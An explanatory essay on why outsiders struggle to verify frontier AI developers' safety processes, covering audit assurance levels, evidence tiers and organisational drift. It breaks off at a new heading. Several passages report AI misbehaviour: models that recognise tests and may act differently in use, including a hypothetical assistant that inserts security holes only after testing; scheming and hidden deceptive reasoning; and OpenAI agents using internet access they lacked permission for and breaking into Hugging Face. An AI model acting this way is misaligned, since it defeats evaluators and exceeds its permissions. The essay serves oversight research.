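# Why AI Companies' Internal Safety Processes Are Hard to Verify from Outside

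## What are outside reviewers asked to verify?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards it applies when it finds them, and who decides. Twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The policies deal mostly with catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems.

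The companies say they follow these frameworks, but outsiders can rarely tell whether they do. Homewood and colleagues trace the difficulty to an information gap between the staff who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, rival companies, and even the company's own board and senior managers. A law California passed in 2025 tries to narrow this gap. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) describes the arrangement, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies gain powers to check the industry's claims.

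### One model, from test to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a new model. Its staff first test for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code or giving useful help with a biological weapon, and they push the model hard to find the most it can do. According to the system card for an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning-effort setting and everyday safety, such as the handling of disallowed content, at the lowest. A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model, and it usually gives readers the name of a test and a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers rarely get the exact conditions of the test and cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

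Next, the staff compare the results with a threshold in the framework. OpenAI concluded that neither model in the August update reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (roughly, the capacity to speed up AI research), so it kept the safeguards it already used for GPT-5.6. The public sees conclusions like this one, but most of the reasoning that connects them to the scores stays in internal documents.

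If the model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or tighten security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with an account can test the refusals. Outsiders can see little of how the filters and security measures are designed, partly for good reason, since a detailed description would help an attacker.

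The next step is internal review, in which a safety team or committee examines the test results and safeguards and advises whoever makes the final decision. Outsiders may learn that the review took place, but they do not see the release checklist, the record of who objected, or the log of questions staff passed up to senior managers. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer has reasons to hurry this step because it also competes on speed and market position, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early.

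A decision to release a model is the most public step in the sequence. If the company instead holds the model back, or uses it internally without announcing it (internal deployment), the public may see nothing.

After release, staff watch for misuse and unexpected behaviour and adjust the safeguards. Some of this later appears in reports on misuse or incidents, but dismissed alerts, near misses and small changes to filter settings stay inside the company.

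This sequence produces two kinds of claim. An output claim describes how the model behaves under test, such as that it refuses certain requests or cannot write a particular exploit. A process claim describes what the company did or decided, such as that it ran the test before launch or that a committee reviewed the safeguards. Most of the promises in a safety framework are process claims, but most outside review examines output claims.

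### Verification, evaluation and audit

People in the field often use these three words loosely. Brundage and colleagues give them separate meanings:

- Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example that a company used the amount of computing power it reported.
- Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it.
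- An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give others assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

An audit in this sense normally includes both of the other activities. What Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Audits vary in how much the auditor still relies on the company's word.

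Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" to "audit" for a check against a company's self-imposed policy, because audits usually concern legal duties, follow more formal procedures and give more assurance. They distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company did what its safety framework commits it to do, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is enough to contain the risk.

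A company can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. For example, a framework might require a developer to give every new model a multiple-choice test on dangerous biology, add safeguards if the model gets more than 80 percent of the answers right, and get a committee's approval before release. If a model scores 74 percent and is released with the committee's approval and no extra safeguards, a compliance reviewer who finds this in the records has to pass the company. An adequacy reviewer could fail it on the same records, because a multiple-choice test is poor evidence of whether a model can coach a novice through laboratory work, and nobody has shown that the danger starts at 80 percent. In principle, a developer could also breach its framework and make the model safer by quietly replacing a weak test with a better one.

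Outsiders already attempt both kinds of review from published documents alone. In 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0 percent meant the framework left a principle out, and 100 percent meant the company had put measures in place in exemplary fashion, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that the grades did not take account of all its safety work. DeepMind may be right, but a reader of the published framework cannot check, which is a weakness of this form of adequacy review.

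Compliance is harder to judge from documents, unless the company has promised to publish something, because anyone can see whether it has. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. If OpenAI had promised only to carry out the assessments, the Midas Project would have had no basis for the accusation.

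### Who does the reviewing

Three groups do most of the outside review of frontier developers. The first is specialised evaluation organisations, mostly nonprofits. These include METR and Apollo Research, two of the most active, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Apollo concentrates on deception by AI models. The second group is government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The third is conventional security auditors, who certify companies against general information-security standards. Anthropic, for example, holds ISO 27001 certification.

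The first two groups are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI for safety. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Security auditing is a much larger and older profession, but its standard checks were not designed for AI-specific problems such as protecting model weights. Outside scrutiny of those problems is far less developed.

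Nearly all of the AI-specific work consists of testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". The 2025 release of OpenAI's o3 model is a fair example. According to its system card, o3 was part of the first launch under a new version of the company's safety framework, so the release would have been a natural occasion to ask whether the company was following the new rules. The outside work that OpenAI described in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) was useful, but it concerned the model. OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as testers, and said that it gave assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

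Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. Few had gray-box access, which opens some of the internals, such as the model's written reasoning, or white-box access, which opens all of them. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They worked under confidential, separately negotiated contracts whose terms varied. Brundage and colleagues found no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. They partly blamed the developers' claims, which were often too vague to confirm or refute.

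There were exceptions in which reviewers examined the company's reasoning as well as its model. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document so that it could state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish.

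A reviewer can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer's flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. The public interface may resist every attack while the servers that store the weights are less well protected, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the reviewer examined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at three things together: models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, which covers how people make decisions and who answers for them.

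### The four assurance levels

Outside reviews differ greatly in depth. A company that "passed an outside audit" may have given reviewers a test account for three weeks or free access to its premises for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark the difference. A level describes how much confidence an audit supports, whatever the verdict, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

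| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; safety documents and decision records; samples of logs; staff interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
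| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

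The main divide is between the second and third levels. Auditors at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. They try to catch a company that is lying only at the third and fourth levels, and the fourth is meant to be reliable even between rival states checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

For process claims, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters just as much. Brundage and colleagues give an output claim as a typical level 1 conclusion, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In their level 2 example, the auditors repeated the company's own capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A level 1 auditor may read the release policy and interview key staff, but largely accepts the company's account. A level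 2 auditor examines the decision records and can find that the company departed from its policy, though only in the areas sampled.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judge level 3 at least very difficult at present, and level 4 infeasible. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and launched an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits, as The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. The scale is a proposal by people who want more auditing, and no standards body backs it. Its most useful part is its lists of what each kind of audit would miss, because readers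 can use them to judge how far to trust a favourable result.

### What has changed since December 2025

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Largely because of this accident, outside review went further inside OpenAI that year than it had before. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

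In a separate pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on the company's statement.

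In September, six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments as centred on independent audits and internal controls. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. Outside reviewers are therefore now asked to assess practices as well as models, although nobody has settled what an assessment of practices must contain.

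The most concrete result so far is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Four organisations will place embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily within the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them during training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does as its developers intend) and, separately, monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse models during training,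 mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments, as announced, is a compliance review. Transluce comes closest to judging a company process, since it will examine whether OpenAI's tests are adequate, but that covers only one part of the framework and doesn't establish compliance. ITPro quotes OpenAI's description of what assessors may receive: model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the researchers responsible. The description does not mention records of how the company decided to release a model.

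As of mid-November 2026, no developer or auditor seems to have announced a completed level 2 audit, although Brundage and colleagues had thought such audits could become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies invested in the groundwork. The closest case is the METR and Redwood pilot, which had access to code, documents and staff similar to that of a level 2 audit. But the pilot involved two people for three weeks and covered one monitoring system, whereas level 2 requires months of work and interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams. Apollo Research's four months of work would be long enough, but it examines whether OpenAI's models try to escape control. A level 2 auditor would also have to check whether OpenAI's managers followed their own rules.

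## Why are claims about procedures harder to check than claims about model outputs?

Suppose a developer releases a new model and makes two claims about it. The first is an output claim, that the model fails at a hazardous task such as writing a working exploit for a particular piece of software. The second is a process claim, that the safety team reviewed the test results beforehand and could have stopped the release.

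An outside tester with access to the model can check the output claim by running the task again. The tester can reword the request, give the model more time or better tools, and try a hundred times. A few clear successes would refute the claim. If the model keeps failing, the tester can be more confident in the claim the more skill and effort went into the attempts. The tester doesn't have to rely on the company staff's records for any of this.

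Claims about outputs are easier to check only if someone outside the company reruns the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways states could check each other's AI work, rates developers' self-reported results as giving "very little confidence" on their own. A reader who believes a published score is also believing a claim about process, that someone ran the test properly and reported it honestly. Outside testers also need to know that the model they test is the one customers use. In the level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model's behaviour to confirm that customers are using the version the auditors examined.

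Nobody can rerun the safety team's review, so someone checking it has to infer what happened from minutes, emails, tickets and people's memories, nearly all of which come from the company itself. The claim also has three parts, and each could be false while the others are true: the team received the results before release, it examined them properly, and it had the power to stop the launch. The third part depends on what would have happened if the team had objected. If the team approved the release, the records will contain no veto, whether or not the team could have used one.

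Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem, because they often have to check that a manager really reviewed some figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets out four ways to check in *AS 2201*, ranked from least to most evidence ordinarily produced: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the procedure again. Asking staff is not enough by itself.

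Performing a control again is the closest equivalent to rerunning a model test. This works well for a bank reconciliation, because the auditor can redo the sums and compare the answers, but only partly for a safety review. An outside expert could read the same test results and judge whether the team's conclusion about release was defensible. That would not show whether the team had read the results before launch.

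Reviewers also have few cases to examine. A company may approve thousands of payments a year, so an auditor can check a large sample. Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so a year's records would hold three or four major release decisions, each made in different circumstances.

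### Four tiers of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a compliance reviewer could use into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Each tier is relevant to a different part of the claim about the safety team.

Structural sources describe how a company intends to govern itself. They include organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives, and written representations (signed statements, typically by managers, about their responsibilities and actions). A reviewer could learn from these that the safety team exists, whom it reports to, and whether company policy gives it a veto. If the policy gives the team only an advisory role, that casts doubt on the claim that it could have stopped the release. But charts and policies are too general to show whether anyone followed them for that release. A signed statement can address the release directly,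 and signing may make a manager more careful, but it is still the company's own account.

Procedural sources, such as process documents, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets, show how a company puts its policies into practice. A reviewer might find that the testers sent their report to the safety team on a Monday, the head of the team approved it on Wednesday, and the model was released on Friday. The reviewer can check that these dates are consistent with each other and with the policy. But the approval email would look the same whether people debated the report for two days or skimmed it for two minutes, so the reviewer can't tell how carefully it was considered. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect reviewers to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

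Operational sources include staff interviews, message threads, meetings, and walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish and notes who does each step. These are the most useful sources for finding out whether the team's review was serious. A reviewer could ask the analysts which results worried them, read the thread in which they said so, and see whether anything changed. Interviews may also show whether staff believed they could say no. But memories fade, and employees may censor what they tell an outsider. A reviewer can also only sit in on future meetings, and a thorough discussion in December is weak evidence about a release the previous September.

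Homewood and colleagues place external inquiries in the operational tier too. If an outside firm tested the model, the reviewer can ask the firm when it delivered its findings and whether the safety team ever asked about them. The firm's record is unusually valuable because the AI company did not write it.

Technical sources come from the model and the infrastructure around it, and include test results, system logs, monitoring tools, and in some cases the weights. Homewood and colleagues expect this tier to give stakeholders the most assurance. That is reasonable for a commitment such as keeping a filter switched on, but technical sources can check only part of the claim about the safety team. Logs can show when a test finished, which would disprove the claim if the test finished after launch. Comparing digital fingerprints, as Gomez and colleagues suggest, can show whether the company shipped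 the version that staff tested. Neither method can show whether anybody thought about the result.

A reviewer therefore needs several tiers of sources to test the whole claim, and the most basic reviews will not provide them. The minimalist option that Homewood and colleagues describe for a company's first review relies only on structural sources. That reviewer could find the safety team on an organisation chart and read that it has a veto, but could learn little about this release. The next option adds procedural documents and staff interviews, which is probably the minimum needed.

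### How much a signed checklist proves

A record is weaker evidence that staff followed a procedure if it would often exist even when they had skipped it.

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't yet seen any records thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the safety team carried out its review. The company then produces a signed checklist. Staff occasionally lose forms, so assume that a checklist turns up after 98 percent of real reviews. Staff also sign forms out of habit or to meet a deadline, so assume that one turns up 70 percent of the time when they skipped the review.

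Out of 1,000 such releases, 800 would have had a real review and 200 would not. Signed checklists would exist for 784 of the 800 and for 140 of the 200. Of the 924 releases with a checklist, 85 percent would have had a real review, so a reviewer who sees a checklist can raise their confidence only from 80 percent to 85 percent.

Suppose the reviewer instead finds an independent record, such as an outside tester's notes of a call in which the safety team questioned the tester's findings. If such a record exists after 98 percent of real reviews but only 5 percent of skipped ones, it would exist for 784 releases with a real review and 10 without, and the reviewer's confidence would rise to 99 percent.

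| Record | Exists after a real review | Exists after a skipped review | Confidence if the record exists | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed checklist | 98% | 70% | 85% | 21% |
| Independent record | 98% | 5% | 99% | 8% |

Both records are equally likely to exist after a real review, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how easily each can exist without one. A missing checklist is much more informative than a signed one, since it lowers confidence from 80 percent to 21 percent (last column). Requiring a checklist can therefore help expose a sloppy company, even though a signed checklist is little evidence that a company is careful.

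Collecting more forms strengthens the evidence only slowly. A reviewer would need nine checklists of this quality, all independent of one another, to match the one independent record, and forms that the same team filled in on the same afternoon are not independent.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI companies sign for reviews they skipped, but research on surgical checklists suggests the rate could be higher than 70 percent. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological operations, found the mandatory form in the patient's chart in 93 percent of cases. Staff had completed every item in only 22 percent, so the form was in the chart for roughly nine out of ten operations in which they had not completed it. An inspector who was 80 percent sure that staff had completed the checklist, and then confirmed only that the form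 was in the chart, should have become about 81 percent sure.

An inspector who read the forms would have done far better, because the blank items were visible. Completing the checklist may also matter for patients. The same paper cites research by van Klei and colleagues in which patients whose teams completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying around the time of surgery, while the odds for patients with incomplete checklists were not significantly different. This is a correlation, and teams may find it easier to complete a checklist when the operation is going well.

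Colorado hospitals reported that they used surgical checklists as standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated that use was inconsistent. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher et al., 2015) describes how ten hospitals addressed the disagreement by having trained observers watch the checks as they happened and submit 854 observations. Reviewers could observe an AI company's decisions in the same way only if they were inside the company when it made them.

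US audit firms have had trouble with the same point. The PCAOB (2013) issued an alert after its inspectors had often found serious deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls over the previous three years, and one topic it covered was how auditors test management reviews. According to guidance from the Center for Audit Quality (2019), an industry body, confirming that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked. The auditor should look at how the manager looked for and investigated anything unusual, and what they concluded. For a safety team, that would mean asking for the results it challenged, the questions it sent back and the answers it received.

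### Whether the team could have stopped the release

Even a complete record of a careful review doesn't show whether the team had any power. *AS 2201* requires auditors to check this in an ordinary audit, by determining whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it effectively. But it also says that some things, such as management's philosophy and operating style, leave no documents. Whether a chief executive would let the safety team stop a major launch a week beforehand is largely a matter of operating style, so there may be no record of it to check.

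Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors test a safety framework by looking for documented cases in which it halted or substantially changed a release, and for cases in which the company went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or recorded dissent.

Reviewers can learn much more from these tests when the records contain a relevant case than when they don't. If managers once delayed a launch for two months because the safety team objected, the team had real influence on at least that occasion. If the records hold no such case, the team may be powerless, or it may have fixed every serious problem early, or no model may yet have warranted a halt. Recorded objections that managers overruled are easier to interpret, and one or two could be enough to refute the claim. *AS 2201* makes the general point that it takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working.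 Reviewers should also be a little suspicious of halts, because a company might postpone a product for commercial reasons and credit its safety team.

A developer that says its safety team can veto a release could make the claim easier to check by building the veto into its release software, so that no model can go out without an approval that only the safety team can give. A reviewer could then test part of the claim by trying to push a dummy release through without the approval, instead of having to judge what people would do. Managers might still put pressure on whoever gives the approval, so the reviewer would also need interviews.

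One advantage of process evidence is that it may stay valid longer than the results of model testing. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model to decay quickly, as attackers find new ways around its safeguards, and assurance about governance to decay slowly, because companies seldom change who has the power to decide. A well-supported finding that the safety team can block a release could still hold after several new models have come out.

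### Models that recognise a test

Rerunning a test shows how a model behaves in that test, but the public cares about how it behaves in use. Brundage and colleagues give some reasons why the two may differ. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to harm inside a larger program that chains many steps together. A developer may also loosen a filter or add a tool after the test, changing what the same model can do.

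A less ordinary reason is that the model may behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected a test and switched to a cleaner mode. The argument requires only that an AI system act as if it were reasoning strategically, as the cars did, not that it have desires or consciousness.

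In a simplified case, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it will sometimes insert security holes on purpose. The company gives it 1,000 test tasks and will release it only if it passes them all. If a misaligned assistant has a 1 percent chance of inserting a hole in each task, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The company can therefore be almost certain that an assistant that passes is not misaligned.

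The calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a misaligned assistant can always recognise a test and inserts holes only afterwards, it will pass all 1,000 tests, as an aligned one would, so the company's estimate should stay at 50 percent. A perfect score is then even weaker evidence than the signed form in the checklist example, because the model would always get one whether or not it is safe.

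Current models are somewhere between these extremes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. It scored each model by AUROC, roughly the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

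This shows that models can tell the difference when asked. It doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of the answer, and Li and colleagues did not try to measure either. The measurement is also delicate, since about 11 percent of the variation in the models' ratings of real-use transcripts came from which AI model had produced the transcript, which should have made no difference.

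Some evidence suggests that models' ability to recognize tests appears early in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, whose weights are public, a simple statistical classifier could tell better than chance from the model's internal activity whether it was being tested. For one family, Olmo, the researchers could examine versions from each stage of training. The signal was already present in the base model, before any training to behave as an assistant, and it grew stronger during the next stage. A developer therefore may not be able to remove the signal by adjusting the final steps of training.

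Developers usually track test recognition by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rate rose from 20 percent to 80 percent during training. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that more recent system cards give lower rates from one release to the next. They point out that a falling rate does not show whether the model recognises fewer tests or has stopped mentioning the ones it recognises.

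To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a marker in its final answer when it recognised a test, and to leave both the marker and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The marker largely worked as intended, since it responded strongly when the researchers changed whether the instructions described a test. The experiment shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, but not that any commercial model does this.

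### Why the training history matters

A reader who sees a falling rate in a system card would want to know what the developer did to lower it, which is a question about process. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) addresses this kind of question for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that outsiders should examine how a model was trained as well as the finished model.

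According to Apollo, tests of a finished model will miss scheming only if two conditions both hold. The model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing visibly wrong when anyone could notice. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through, when signs of scheming could still be easy to read. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

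It proposes three kinds of assessment:

- In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run the assessors' tests for them, or can give them direct access so that they can follow up on what they find.
- In data inspections, assessors examine what went into the training, including example conversations, practice tasks and the scores the model received. This can show whether training rewarded the model for scheming, which tests of saved versions cannot establish.
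- In process reviews, the developer keeps a record of what its staff noticed during training and what they did about it, and shares the record with the assessors.

Process reviews matter because developers change how they train a model in response to what they see. Suppose two companies finish with models that pass the same tests and write equally innocent-looking reasoning. During training, both noticed their model cheating on coding tasks. One company found the faulty scoring program that rewarded the cheating, fixed it, and restarted from a point before the problem began. The other kept training and added examples of nicer-looking reasoning each time the cheating appeared, perhaps twenty times. The second company may have trained its model to cheat less, or only to write about it less. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning and the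 model learned to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour.

An outsider who tested the two finished models would get the same results and could not tell which company had done what. Yet the clean results are much better evidence for the first model than for the second. A reviewer has to know something about the process to interpret results like these, so claims that at first seem to be only about the model can be as hard to check as claims about procedures.

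Apollo doubts that developers can settle for themselves whether any intermediate version of a model was gaming its training. A developer's statement that none was rests on private information, so outsiders have little reason to trust it, even if it is true. Apollo has the impression that the staff who work on model behaviour during development are already rushed, and it expects them to face pressure to conclude that any failure was easy to diagnose and fix. Apollo has an interest here because it intends to carry out these assessments.

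Apollo also concedes the main scientific objections. Nobody has seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. It is also unclear how much corrective training of the second company's kind is too much. A reviewer could read a full list of twenty interventions and still have no accepted standard for judging whether it is acceptable or alarming. Apollo is more optimistic about delays, because assessors can work during training and so need not hold up a release, as tests of a finished model often do.

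Process reviews also share the problem of the signed checklist, because the developer writes the record of its own interventions. An assessor who has the saved versions of the model and some of the training data can check the record against them. If the model's reasoning suddenly becomes more polite between two versions and the record lists no change, the assessor can ask what caused the shift.

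## How far can practice inside a company depart from its written procedures?

A reviewer who finds that a developer's records match its safety framework may still be wrong about what staff did. Someone may have falsified the records, but sociologists and safety researchers have also described several ways an organisation can drift from its own documents while everyone in it acts in good faith.

### How organisations drift without anyone lying

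The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered one explanation in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as policies, departments and review procedures, because outsiders see them as signs of a well-run organisation. The structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. When they get in the way, managers are reluctant to abolish them and lose legitimacy, or to enforce them strictly and lose efficiency. Managers instead let daily work run separately from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This arrangement lasts because people assume their colleagues are competent and honest, and don't inspect one another too closely.

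Suppose a developer set up a safety committee partly because governments and large customers expect one. A launch is due on Friday, but one required test will not finish until the following Tuesday. The committee meets on Thursday, as the framework requires, hears that the results so far look fine, and approves the launch. The minutes record the meeting accurately. Nobody asks whether the missing result matters, because the committee trusts the testers to speak up if it does, and the testers assume the committee took it into account.

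Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel distinguish between work as imagined, which is how the people who write procedures picture a job, and work as done. Procedures usually assume that staff have enough time and that conditions stay the same. For example, a developer's framework might require staff to test the final model, but engineers might fix a bug after testing has begun. If starting again would mean missing the launch, the testers might repeat only a few of the most important tests on the new version and record that testing is complete.

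That may have been a sensible decision. Skilled workers adjust procedures all the time, and in some industries they can halt an employer's operations by following every rule exactly. A reviewer therefore can't count every departure as a failure, and has to find out whether the people involved understood the risk.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a slower kind of drift. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, analysed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and accepted the risk. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat something unexpected as normal after seeing it repeatedly without harm. She found that managers had largely followed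 NASA's rules throughout, so a compliance review might well have passed them.

At the AI developer, a similar process would begin after Friday's launch went well. The committee might approve the next model with two tests unfinished, and a year later staff might consider late results normal.

A reviewer can look for each of these explanations in a different place. Decoupling is most likely where a company adopted a procedure mainly for an outside audience. Work as done is likely to differ most from work as imagined where the people who wrote the procedure have never carried it out. Normalisation develops over time, so a reviewer could miss it by examining only the latest release, and would do better to compare that release with the previous three or four.

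### Four gaps in a release decision

For a reviewer, it also matters what kind of gap has opened up, because each kind leaves different traces.

| Gap | Example | What the company's records may show |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped step | A product team tries out a new model on customers without telling the safety committee | Nothing, because the committee never opened a file |
| A step done too late to matter | Testers report their results after managers have committed to a launch date | A full set of results, dated before the launch |
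| A step done by people who cannot say no | An analyst reviews the results but has no way to stop the launch | A completed review with the analyst's name on it |
| A control that does not work | Staff test a model in a sealed environment that has an open internet connection | A description of the sealed environment |

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Reading the board's minutes would not have exposed this, because they would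 not mention a test the board had not heard of.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 may be an example of a step done too late. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true. If the tests finished before the launch, a reviewer who compared the dates would have passed OpenAI. To judge whether the results could have affected the launch, the reviewer would also need to know how many days remained after they came in and what a delay would have cost the company by then.

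There is no equally clear public case of AI safety staff who lacked the power to say no. The closest may be an episode described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May 2026, an internal team saw one of the company's AI agents using the internet when it should have had no access. Leaders who dealt with a related security failure in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests staff had been unsure. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone on the team wanted to stop the run and couldn't.

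### Controls that staff wrongly believed in

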